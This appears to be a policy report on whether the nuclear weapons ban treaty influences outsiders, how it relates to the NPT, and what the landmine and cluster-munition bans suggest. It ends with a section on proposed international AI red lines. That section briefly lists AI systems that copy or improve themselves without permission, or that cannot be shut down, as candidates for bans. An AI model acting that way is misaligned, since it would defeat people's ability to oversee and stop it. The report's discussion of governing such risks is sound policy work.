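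A government can also help the victims without being ashamed of the weapons. Vautrin said one of her aims was to strengthen recognition of Polynesia's "decisive" contribution to French nuclear deterrence. When Britain extended its medal to more veterans in 2024, a minister praised them for laying the foundation for decades of security (*More British veterans to receive medal commemorating their nuclear service*). The defence secretary made much the same point a year later, quoted by Paul in *Hundreds more nuclear test veterans to be honoured with medals*. Both governments were thanking people for helping to build the bomb, which is nearly the opposite of attaching stigma to it, so compensation is a poor measure of whether the ban is working.

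### What to look for by the next review

The treaty's review conferences are held every six years unless its members decide otherwise, so the next should take place around 2032. The treaty will be 15 years old by then, and it will be harder to argue that it has not had time to change what nuclear-armed states and their allies do.

The best evidence of success would be an umbrella state joining the treaty, sending foreign nuclear weapons home or withdrawing from nuclear exercises. One case would be enough to show that the theory can work, provided that the ban was a factor in the decision. If Germany and Norway only returned as observers, that would restore the level of engagement they had with the treaty in 2023.

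If the number of usable nuclear warheads fell below its early 2026 level of 9,745, this would be evidence of the ban's influence only if officials or legislators in a nuclear-armed state could be shown to have acted partly because of the treaty. Without that link, a deal between Washington, Moscow and Beijing would be a more likely explanation.

Comparing the borrowing costs of companies that make nuclear weapons with those of similar arms companies that don't would reveal more about the ban's effect on finance than counting the banks with policies on nuclear weapons. A trust fund with money to help test victims would be a different kind of success, and a contribution from a country that had tested nuclear weapons and stayed outside the treaty would be notable.

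Failure would be fairly easy to recognise. The number of states hosting foreign nuclear weapons would have risen from seven to eight or nine, all 33 umbrella states would still be helping with nuclear deterrence, and the treaty's only new members would be countries that had never relied on the weapons. The treaty would still bind its parties and might still help people harmed by nuclear tests, but supporters would have little reason left to expect it to change the policy of states outside it.

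## Whether the ban weakens the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A ban that has little effect on the nuclear-armed states could still do harm if it weakened the NPT. The United Nations describes the NPT as the only multilateral treaty that commits the nuclear-weapon states to the goal of disarmament. The treaty also keeps nearly every other country under inspection. So far there is little sign that the ban has damaged the NPT. All three recent failed review conferences broke down over other issues, and no state has left the treaty because of the ban.

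Critics say that the ban offers a rival forum, so governments will put less effort into the NPT. They also say that it sets a weaker inspection standard, which a government could cite when refusing a stronger one, and that it divides the NPT's members, whose review conferences make decisions by consensus. If they are right, ban members should be less active in NPT meetings, stronger inspections should spread more slowly, and at least one review conference should have broken down over the ban.

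### The two safeguards standards

Article III of the NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It does not specify what inspectors may do, which the IAEA's member states worked out in a model agreement in the early 1970s. Under that agreement, inspectors mainly check the material that a state has declared.

The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors working under that model. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors visit other sites at short notice and take environmental samples. More than 140 states now have the protocol in force.

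| | NPT | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members without nuclear weapons | Comprehensive safeguards | Comprehensive safeguards, on the 1970s model |
| Additional Protocol | Voluntary | Voluntary, but some members may not drop it |
| Nuclear-armed members | No safeguards required of the five | Safeguards on declared and undeclared material once they have disarmed |

The ban's formal safeguards standard is no weaker than the NPT's. But the negotiators wrote the older safeguards model into the text after most countries had accepted the Additional Protocol, so a government that dislikes the protocol can now cite a recent treaty that does not require it.

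The clause that stops members from dropping the protocol is also narrower than its supporters suggest. In the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, article 3 protects safeguards obligations "in force at the time of entry into force of this Treaty". The next paragraph adds "for that State Party", but this one does not, so read literally it covers only obligations a member had accepted by January 2021, when the treaty took effect. Even if the clause means the date the treaty took effect for each member, a state that accepts the protocol after joining the ban could later drop it without breaking article 3. The NPT has no such clause. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021, which the NPT itself did not forbid.

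The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections, although each has volunteered some civilian sites. The ban's stricter safeguards for former nuclear powers apply to any state that had the weapons after 7 July 2017. South Africa disarmed long before that date, so it counts as an ordinary member. A state that joins with its weapons need not start negotiating those safeguards until it has finished disarming, and disarmament could take ten years. In the meantime, an international authority that the ban's members have yet to designate would carry out the inspections.

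### Which treaty comes first

The ban's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation, but Article 18 preserves earlier agreements only where they are consistent with the ban. Critics take this to mean that the ban overrides the NPT wherever the two conflict.

That reading is correct between two members of the ban, but it matters only if the NPT requires something the ban forbids, and examples are hard to find. The closest is article V of the NPT, which promises members a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea governments abandoned decades ago. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two states that share only the earlier treaty remain bound by it, so a ban member still owes all its NPT duties to the United States, Russia and every other NPT party outside the ban.

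A more serious worry is that a government could leave the NPT, stay in the ban and claim that it still rejected nuclear weapons. This is legally possible because the ban does not require its members to belong to the NPT. It would be an odd way to pursue a bomb, though, because the ban would remain an obstacle. It forbids more than the NPT does and takes four times as long to leave. A standard IAEA safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state stays in the NPT. A ban member that left the NPT would therefore need a new agreement, because the ban would still require it to accept comprehensive safeguards.

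### The ban as a way of carrying out article VI

Supporters say the ban puts the NPT into practice. Article VI obliges "each of the Parties", not just the five nuclear-weapon states, to pursue negotiations in good faith on "effective measures" for disarmament. Ban states say they did this by negotiating the treaty. Critics answer that a measure cannot be effective if no nuclear-armed state accepts it.

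Article VI does not specify who must take part in the negotiations, so the ban states can reasonably count their treaty as a contribution. The five nuclear-weapon states still have their own duty to negotiate, and criticising the ban does not fulfil it. The last disarmament treaty any of them negotiated was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010.

At the end of the 2026 review conference, the American delegate said, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Rauf, who used to work on verification policy at the IAEA, calls this an inversion of the treaty. He adds that Canada, a NATO member that has not joined the ban, rejected the American view and asked the nuclear-weapon states to honour their word. The dispute over article VI therefore also divides states outside the ban. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* traces the NPT's strain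 to governments treating its linked duties as separate in this way, a problem that would exist without the ban.

Ban members regularly say that the two treaties are compatible. The agenda for their 2025 meeting included an item on how the ban complements the existing rules (United Nations, 2025). Participants said the same at the 2026 review conference, according to VNA's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Such statements are easy to make, so what these governments do at NPT meetings is better evidence.

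The ban's members remain active in the NPT. Do Hung Viet, who presided over the NPT's 2026 review conference, is the UN ambassador of Vietnam, one of the first ten countries to ratify the ban. Six months later he addressed the ban's conference. Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, all ban members, negotiated in New York as part of the New Agenda Coalition, which also includes Brazil and Egypt. The coalition complained in a statement that the nuclear-weapon states had shown less flexibility than many others (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The complaint is partisan, but governments that had given up on the NPT would have had little reason to make it.

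### What blocked agreement in 2015, 2022 and 2026

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue.

| Conference | What blocked agreement | Who could not agree | The ban at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Plan for a conference on a Middle East zone | United States, United Kingdom and Canada objected | Did not exist |
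| 2022 | References to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant | Russia objected | In force for 19 months |
| 2026 | Paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme | United States and Iran | In force for five years |

Governments adopted the ban in 2017, so it cannot have caused the 2015 NPT conference to fail. That failure probably contributed to the ban, since it helped campaigners argue that the NPT would never produce disarmament. NPT conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 had also ended without an agreed final document.

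The 2022 conference was a better test. The ban was new, its members had held their first meeting only weeks earlier, and the nuclear powers strongly disliked it. But the draft final document contained a sentence recording the ban's adoption and entry into force, and the Western nuclear powers were prepared to accept the document. Only Russia blocked it, because of text about the Ukrainian power station its troops had occupied.

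On the first day of the 2026 conference, the United States objected to Iran becoming one of the vice-presidents, with support from Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) reports that the American delegation had wanted to demand a vote, which could have stopped the conference before it began, but other governments persuaded it not to.

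American and Israeli forces had attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. The United States wanted the final document to criticise Iran for breaching its safeguards obligations. Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks on sites under those same safeguards. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the two delegations held to their positions on the paragraph about Iran for all four weeks. The last version said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

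Other disputes could have made the conference fail even without this one. Russian objections had apparently led negotiators to drop paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, which angered South Korea, Japan and several European governments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran war as the primary cause of the failure and also blames the five powers for resisting serious talk about disarmament, but does not mention the ban. Rauf sees the quarrel over Iran as only the trigger, and the nuclear-armed states' refusal to accept new commitments as the deeper cause.

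### The ban in the 2026 draft

The ban caused some friction in New York. Rauf, who sympathises with it, reports that France resisted even a neutral reference to its existence. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that negotiators kept a reference in the final draft, but IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026) notes that the draft did not discuss what the ban requires.

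They lost much more elsewhere in the text. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The final draft dropped the statement that disarmament was urgent, the criticism of expanding arsenals, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

The American delegate said afterwards that his government had been ready to join a consensus on this draft, which included the reference to the ban. Russia regretted that Viet had not put the draft to the conference. At least two of the five nuclear-weapon states could therefore accept the reference. Because Viet never asked for a decision, France did not have to say whether it would have blocked the whole document over one sentence, and its delegation's final instructions remain unknown.

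Thailand told the conference that the ban's 99 members were a majority of the NPT's parties, but that figure included states that had signed but not ratified. Even so, so many NPT members have endorsed the ban that it is hard to call them a breakaway group. States that rely on nuclear weapons and states that want them eliminated were already divided before the ban. The ban has made that division more visible and may have made some governments less willing to compromise.

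Governments might also prefer the ban's conference because it can reach agreement more easily. In May, NPT negotiators dropped language about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, while the ban's members could adopt their own appeal in December with no nuclear-armed state present.

Six months after the NPT conference, the UNIDIR commentary *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found continuing divisions over the treaty's three main subjects: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A dispute about the ban could directly account for only the divisions over disarmament.

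### The Middle East zone

Two of the three conferences broke down over the Middle East. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. Arab states accepted an indefinite extension as part of a package that included a Middle East resolution sponsored by the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. The resolution called on every state in the region outside the NPT to join and accept full IAEA safeguards, and called for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

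Israel is now the only state in the region outside the NPT. In 2010 the NPT's members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never took place. In 2015 Arab governments pushed for a new conference with a fixed deadline, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada refused. CIRGOM, a research group at Laval University in Quebec, attributes the 2015 failure to disagreement over the conditions for negotiating the zone.

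Arab governments then took their blocked issue to the General Assembly, where a majority could act, as the ban's sponsors had done with theirs two years earlier. In 2018 the Assembly told the Secretary-General to hold a conference every year until the region had a treaty. The conference first met in November 2019 and had held six sessions by the end of 2025. The next was due in November 2026, and the participants had announced no treaty by 4 December.

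Israel has declined to take part. It neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, though Rauf puts its arsenal at 80 to 90 warheads. Its governments have long argued that peace and recognition by its neighbours must come before disarmament. They also doubt that those neighbours would comply with the NPT, since the IAEA has found Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran in breach of their safeguards obligations while they were members. Arab governments reply that waiting for peace lets Israel postpone the question indefinitely. The attacks on Iran have probably hardened both positions. Israel bombed a programme that it did not trust inspectors to contain. Iran learned that accepting inspectors did not protect its sites, and the IAEA lost track of some of Iran's nuclear material.

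The other states could start a zone without Israel, as Latin American states did without Argentina, Brazil and Cuba. They could ban the hosting of foreign weapons and inspect one another, which might be useful if Saudi Arabia or Türkiye came to fear an Iranian bomb. But no zone has begun with a nuclear-armed state inside its region. None of the Latin American holdouts had a bomb, and South Africa had dismantled its own before the African zone began.

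Arab governments would also lose some leverage by starting without Israel. They have used the zone mainly to press Israel to disarm, and a treaty among themselves would add to their own obligations without limiting Israel's arsenal. A partial zone could make it less likely that another country in the region builds a bomb, but it could not remove Israel's weapons or give members an Israeli promise not to use them.

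### Whether anyone has left or relaxed inspections

The NPT still has 191 parties by the UN's count. North Korea is the only state to have announced that it was leaving for good, and it did so in 2003, long before the ban. Iranian politicians have threatened to leave too, and Iran, which has not signed the ban, suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, but the reason they gave was the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

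No state is known to have given up the Additional Protocol or weakened its safeguards since joining the ban. This is reassuring but does not rule out a slower effect. A government that would otherwise have accepted the protocol might now decline, and this would go unnoticed if the government never announced its decision.

### What would decide the matter

Researchers could look for that slower effect by comparing ban members with similar countries outside the ban. If members accepted the Additional Protocol at the same rate as the others before 2017 but fell behind afterwards, the critics' case on inspections would be much stronger. Researchers could also check whether members that had no comprehensive safeguards agreement when they joined the ban met its 18-month deadline. If they did so after ignoring the NPT's deadline for years, the ban would have strengthened inspections.

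Testing the charge about division depends more on diplomatic records. French diplomatic instructions from May 2026 would show whether France was ready to block the final document because it mentioned the ban. Budget and staffing records from the foreign ministries of Austria, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa would show whether work on the ban had taken staff away from work on the NPT.

The clearest public test will come at the next NPT review conference, in 2031. If the regional disputes have eased by then and the conference still fails because its members cannot agree on a sentence about the ban, the critics will have a case they do not have now. Even then, it would be an open question whether the governments that insisted on the sentence or those that refused it were more to blame.

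## What happened to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions

The nuclear ban has been in force for less than six years, a short time to judge its effect on countries that have not joined. The bans on antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) have a longer record, and governments made both without the United States, Russia or China. For about 25 years, most countries outside the landmine treaty moved towards its rules. The cluster munitions treaty had less influence on countries outside it. Since 2023, the United States has sent both weapons to Ukraine, and five countries that border Russia have left the landmine treaty.

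### Two treaties made outside the usual talks

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, sometimes decades after a war. Governments first addressed mines through a UN convention on inhumane weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 they agreed to new restrictions but not a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a full ban to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. At the negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for mines packed together with antitank weapons. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

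A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Any that fail to explode act like mines. After the same UN talks stalled over these weapons in 2006, Norway started separate negotiations, which ended in Dublin in May 2008.

American allies worried that joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions would stop them from fighting alongside the United States. The convention's official background paper (2026) acknowledges that the ban on assistance matters for members allied with non-members. The drafters therefore added article 21, which lets members take part in joint operations with countries that may use the weapons. Most NATO members joined. The nuclear ban has no such article, which is one reason umbrella states would find it harder to join.

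### What non-members did

The figures below come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and Mines Action Canada (2026). Both organisations campaign for the treaties, but they publish evidence that weakens their case, including violations by member states.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1999 | 2010 |
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Members that have left | 5 | 1 |
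| Stocks destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, 179 million bomblets |
| Non-members that make them or keep the option | 15 | 18 |
| Non-members that used them, mid-2025 to 2026 | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |

More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of ICBL-CMC, which campaigns against both weapons, says that as many as 40 had stopped, including four that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). The list of possible producers had shrunk to 12 by 2025, then grew to 15 in a year. Only five of those 15 appear to be actively making or developing mines, including Poland, which has just left the treaty.

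Exports changed the most. At least nine non-members, including China, Russia and the United States, formally suspended exports, and between 1999 and late 2024 the campaigners could not conclusively document any transfer of mines between states. However, mine clearers in Afghanistan found Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, after Iran said it had stopped exporting. The treaty cannot be the only cause of the change, because the United States suspended exports in 1992, five years before governments signed the treaty.

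Landmine stockpiles have fallen less than the estimates suggest. ICBL-CMC estimated that countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty held about 160 million mines in 1999 and less than 50 million in 2025. But an earlier estimate put China's stock alone at 110 million, and in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. Most of the apparent fall therefore comes from correcting the estimate for China, and nobody outside China can check the new figure. Russia still has 26.5 million mines and the United States three million.

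Casualty totals are a poor measure of whether non-members are complying. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the rise partly to new mines, particularly in Myanmar, and partly to Syrians returning to already contaminated land.

Non-members have shown much less restraint with cluster munitions. Campaigners found evidence of new production in nine countries between mid-2025 and mid-2026, including China, India, Russia and South Korea. Israel resumed production after saying in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped. Russia used North Korean cluster munitions in attacks on Ukraine. Of the 1,063 people known to have been killed or injured by these weapons in 2025, at least 927 were in Ukraine.

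The cluster munitions treaty has worked better among its members. Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008. Even some non-members now find the weapons embarrassing. In September 2026, ICBL-CMC announced that Thailand had admitted using them and that states had condemned any use.

### How campaigners stigmatised the landmine

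In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price gave an early account of why the campaign against landmines succeeded. Surgeons and aid workers first collected figures on injuries, which turned mines from a technical matter for armies into a humanitarian one. In what Price calls "grafting", campaigners then linked mines to rules that governments already accepted, such as the duty to spare civilians, and to the stigma of chemical weapons. They also pressed officials to explain in public why their armies needed mines. This reversed the burden of proof, and governments that wanted to be seen as good international citizens found the demand hard to answer.

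The humanitarian conferences on nuclear weapons followed much the same method, but they had less new evidence of harm. Surgeons were treating new mine victims every week, while nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Price wrote within a year of the signing, so he explains how the treaty came about better than whether it would last. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts that found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome, and campaigners used this finding widely. It is therefore hard to tell from Price's account whether a general who later gave up mines was ashamed of them or had simply concluded that he could do without them.

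### Bower's test of treaties without great powers

Adam Bower's dissertation, *Norm development without the great powers*, asked whether a treaty can create an influential norm after it enters into force if the most powerful states reject it. He later developed the dissertation into a book, *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), which compares the landmine treaty with the Rome Statute. The Rome Statute created the International Criminal Court to try people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties.

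Bower examined how members carried out each treaty and how non-members behaved and justified themselves. According to *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Birdsall's (2018) review of the book, he found that several non-members had partly adopted the landmine rule and supported an eventual complete ban. Others tried to avoid the rule by relying on weaker agreements that allow some mines. Both groups, he argued, had to deal with a rule they officially rejected. The court had a smaller effect, although non-members made some accommodations to it.

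Bower considered three reasons for the difference. The court requires more complicated changes, but he did not think this alone could explain the result. The court also intrudes further on a state's sovereignty, since it can put a country's leaders on trial, while a mine ban takes away one weapon. Finally, the court depends on powerful states for resources and cooperation, which gives them ways to obstruct it, whereas campaigners and ordinary members can monitor a mine ban by themselves.

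By these criteria, the nuclear ban looks more like the court. Giving up a nuclear arsenal would be a larger sacrifice than giving up mines, and verifying the destruction of warheads would need the nuclear powers' help.

Birdsall reports that Bower also considered how both treaties might have fared with great-power support, and concluded that going ahead without it had not, on balance, harmed either cause. He wrote that such treaties "can prove a successful approach to creating strong international norms". That was a reasonable reading of the landmine record in 2017, but he had only two cases and could not yet know how non-members and threatened members would behave during a large war in Europe.

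### The American record

For three decades the United States came close to obeying the landmine treaty without joining it. After the Gulf war of 1991, its only known use of antipersonnel mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It suspended exports in 1992, stopped production later in the decade and paid for more mine clearance abroad than any other country did.

This restraint depended on who was president. ICBL-CMC took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 when Donald Trump lifted the limits, and removed it again after Joe Biden restored them in June 2022. Biden's policy committed the United States not to help anyone do what the treaty forbids, except in Korea.

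On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later it announced a second delivery. Ukraine had asked for the mines, although as a member of the Mine Ban Treaty it had promised never to acquire or use any. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but the second delivery went ahead.

Trump's administration reversed Biden's limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The article also reports visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, but the system, called Gator, can also carry antipersonnel mines. The campaigners list the United States only as a possible user.

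The United States never came as close to complying with the ban on cluster munitions as it did with the ban on landmines. It used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using its less reliable types by the end of 2018, but it dropped the deadline in 2017 because it had no adequate replacement.

Biden approved the first delivery of cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. Common Dreams (2024) reports five approved transfers of artillery shells and ballistic missiles by April 2024, and JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* (2025) reports at least seven transfers by October 2024. Biden called the first a difficult decision and defended it in public. As Price would expect, he had to justify the weapon, but he was able to do so.

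American policy has since moved further from the ban. In September 2025 Israel agreed to make cluster munitions for the United States over three years. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) finds no sign of new American production yet but says the United States appears to be planning it. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch says the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine.

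### The members that left

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) records that its withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect on 6 March 2025 and that 47 countries condemned it. The official paper for the 2026 review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) used milder terms, describing the withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined that convention.

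Twelve days after Lithuania's exit, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes their stated reason, the "security situation in our region".

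Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers. By 2025 estimates, that would give it the largest known stock after Russia's. Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028. The National reports that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, which would further weaken the restraint on exports.

The withdrawals are odd because the armies concerned had recently said they could manage without mines. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not regard mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 Latvia's commander said that other weapons were far more efficient and that mines did little against mechanised infantry. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need for us to withdraw".

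The generals may have changed their views, and the word "currently" had allowed for that. The US commitment to European defence also became much less certain early in 2025. But the speed of the decisions suggests that governments also wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would fight. Poland's order is harder to explain as a mere gesture because it is so large.

The landmine treaty's withdrawal rule also gave governments that feared war a reason to leave early. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. This rule prevented Ukraine from leaving. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow, and it has since made and used mines, some dropped by drones. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that several states objected. The nuclear ban has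 a similar rule, so a member that expected a war might leave that treaty early too.

### A failing norm, or only Russia's neighbours?

At the start of 2025, eight members of the landmine treaty had a land border with Russia. Five have since left, and Ukraine openly violates the treaty. The other two are Belarus, which is Russia's ally, and Norway, which joined the protests against the withdrawals. Norway's border with Russia is short and far to the north, but its case shows that a member can follow the treaty even if it borders Russia and fears it.

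Every country that has left borders Russia. Romania and Germany remain members, as do Japan and the Philippines, which have reasons to worry about China. Lebanon joined during a conflict. The withdrawals have therefore been regional so far, and the 162 members are still a large majority of the world's states.

Even if these countries only recalculated, their change of position is not very reassuring. All five had condemned Russia's use of mines and voted each year for the UN resolution promoting the treaty. If the stigma had made mines unthinkable, a greater threat would not have changed their position so fast. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when an attack seemed remote, so they, at least, seem to have treated the ban as a policy for peaceful conditions.

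The American transfers are stronger evidence that the norm is weak than the withdrawals are, because the United States faced no threat of Russian invasion and sent the weapons to help an ally. If Poland and the Baltic states rejoined after the war in Ukraine, the regional explanation for the withdrawals would look right. A withdrawal by a country that feared a neighbour other than Russia would suggest that the norm was failing more generally.

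### When outsiders complied, and whether nuclear weapons fit

States outside the treaties complied most readily when the weapon was of little use to them. The United States could fight in Iraq and Afghanistan almost without antipersonnel mines. Cluster munitions are more useful against troops and vehicles spread over open ground, and these states gave up far fewer of them. Governments with nuclear weapons consider them essential to national survival, so they lack this reason to comply with a ban on possession. They may have little use for launching them, though, since a nuclear strike would rarely help an army win a limited war. This could partly explain why the taboo on use has been stronger than any stigma on ownership.

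Good substitutes also helped the landmine ban. Armies could replace many mines with sensors, guided weapons and charges that a soldier sets off by hand, which the treaty permits. The United States could perhaps replace some nuclear weapons with accurate conventional missiles, but Pakistan and North Korea could not, because they rely on theirs to make up for weaker conventional forces. No conventional weapon can threaten to destroy a whole country suddenly, and that threat is what deters a nuclear attack.

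Private manufacturers had to consider customers and investors. In 1997 campaigners named 47 American companies that had made parts for mines, and 17, including Motorola, promised to stop. Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made mines. Norway's oil fund had excluded the company from its investments 13 years earlier, so any pressure from investors worked slowly. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, but it cited falling orders and difficulty getting exports approved.

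This condition is partly met for nuclear weapons, since publicly traded companies build many of the American systems. However, divestment has not visibly slowed this work, and state-controlled firms dominate the industry in Russia, China and North Korea. State ownership also limited the pressure on landmine makers. India's state manufacturer, for example, was still seeking parts for mines in 2023.

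The most useful condition for the nuclear ban's supporters is that America's allies had joined the landmine treaty. By 2025 every NATO member except the United States belonged to it, and American forces had removed their antipersonnel mines from Italy, Norway and Spain. No state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection has joined the nuclear ban, so the condition does not hold now, but those governments could join without asking a nuclear power to disarm.

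## What the record implies for AI red lines

An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI systems that an international rule would forbid outright. Campaigners for red lines cite the landmine treaty and the nuclear ban as precedents, because smaller countries made both without the largest military powers. These treaties show that smaller countries can write such a rule. The United States and China lead in AI, and whether they would follow a rule they had not written probably depends on what they would have to give up.

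### What the campaign asked for and what it got

In September 2025 CeSIA and The Future Society (2025), in *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and OpenAI's chief scientist. The organisers' examples include bans on:

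- giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons;
- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- systems that help anyone to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission;
- systems that nobody can shut down at once if people lose control of them.

The call's organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That makes the call easier to sign, but governments are most likely to disagree over the definitions.

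Governments had announced no such agreement by 4 December 2026. The closest is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed that September. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the text is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The text also doesn't ban anything, so it is not really a red line.

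The list of signatories is more encouraging than the text. Twelve of the 20 countries rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, and none of those twelve has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. American allies are evidently willing to take a position on AI that the United States has not taken, at least while that position commits them to very little. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France were not on the first list of signatories.

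Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which reports that more than 27 heads of state and government had signed. The groups asked governments to start negotiating thresholds and an authority to verify them. A year earlier, they had hoped for a finished agreement by the end of 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had also called for international red lines that month, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

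In November seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, joined governments in an appeal that President Emmanuel Macron organised from Paris. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that middle powers would start without the United States and China. Members would use trade restrictions to discourage dangerous AI research by countries outside the treaty. No government is known to have taken up the plan.

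Autonomous weapons are the most likely subject of a breakaway treaty negotiation like the one that banned landmines. The UN has discussed these weapons since 2013, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback to a binding treaty. The News' *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* reports that more than 120 countries met in Geneva and agreed only to keep talking for two more years. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the rest. The talks take place under the convention on inhumane weapons, where the need for consensus also blocked a landmine ban in 1996. But armies in Ukraine already find AI-assisted weapons useful, so countries outside a treaty might largely ignore it, as they have the cluster munitions ban.

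### The European Union's bans

The EU has gone furthest in turning red lines into law. Its AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, including social scoring, manipulation that causes serious harm, and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act covers American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, although their governments had no vote on it.

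None of the nuclear treaties has a comparable penalty. Nuclear-armed states do not sell their warheads, so Austria or Ireland cannot threaten to shut them out of a market. AI companies want European customers, and they may find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe.

The bans are narrower than they may sound, however. The Act exempts military and national security uses, and it generally does not cover research before a company puts a system on the market. None of its prohibitions deals with systems that copy themselves. The leading developers do not make their money from social scoring, so their obeying that ban would be little evidence of whether they would obey one that stopped them building a more capable model.

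### Human control of nuclear weapons

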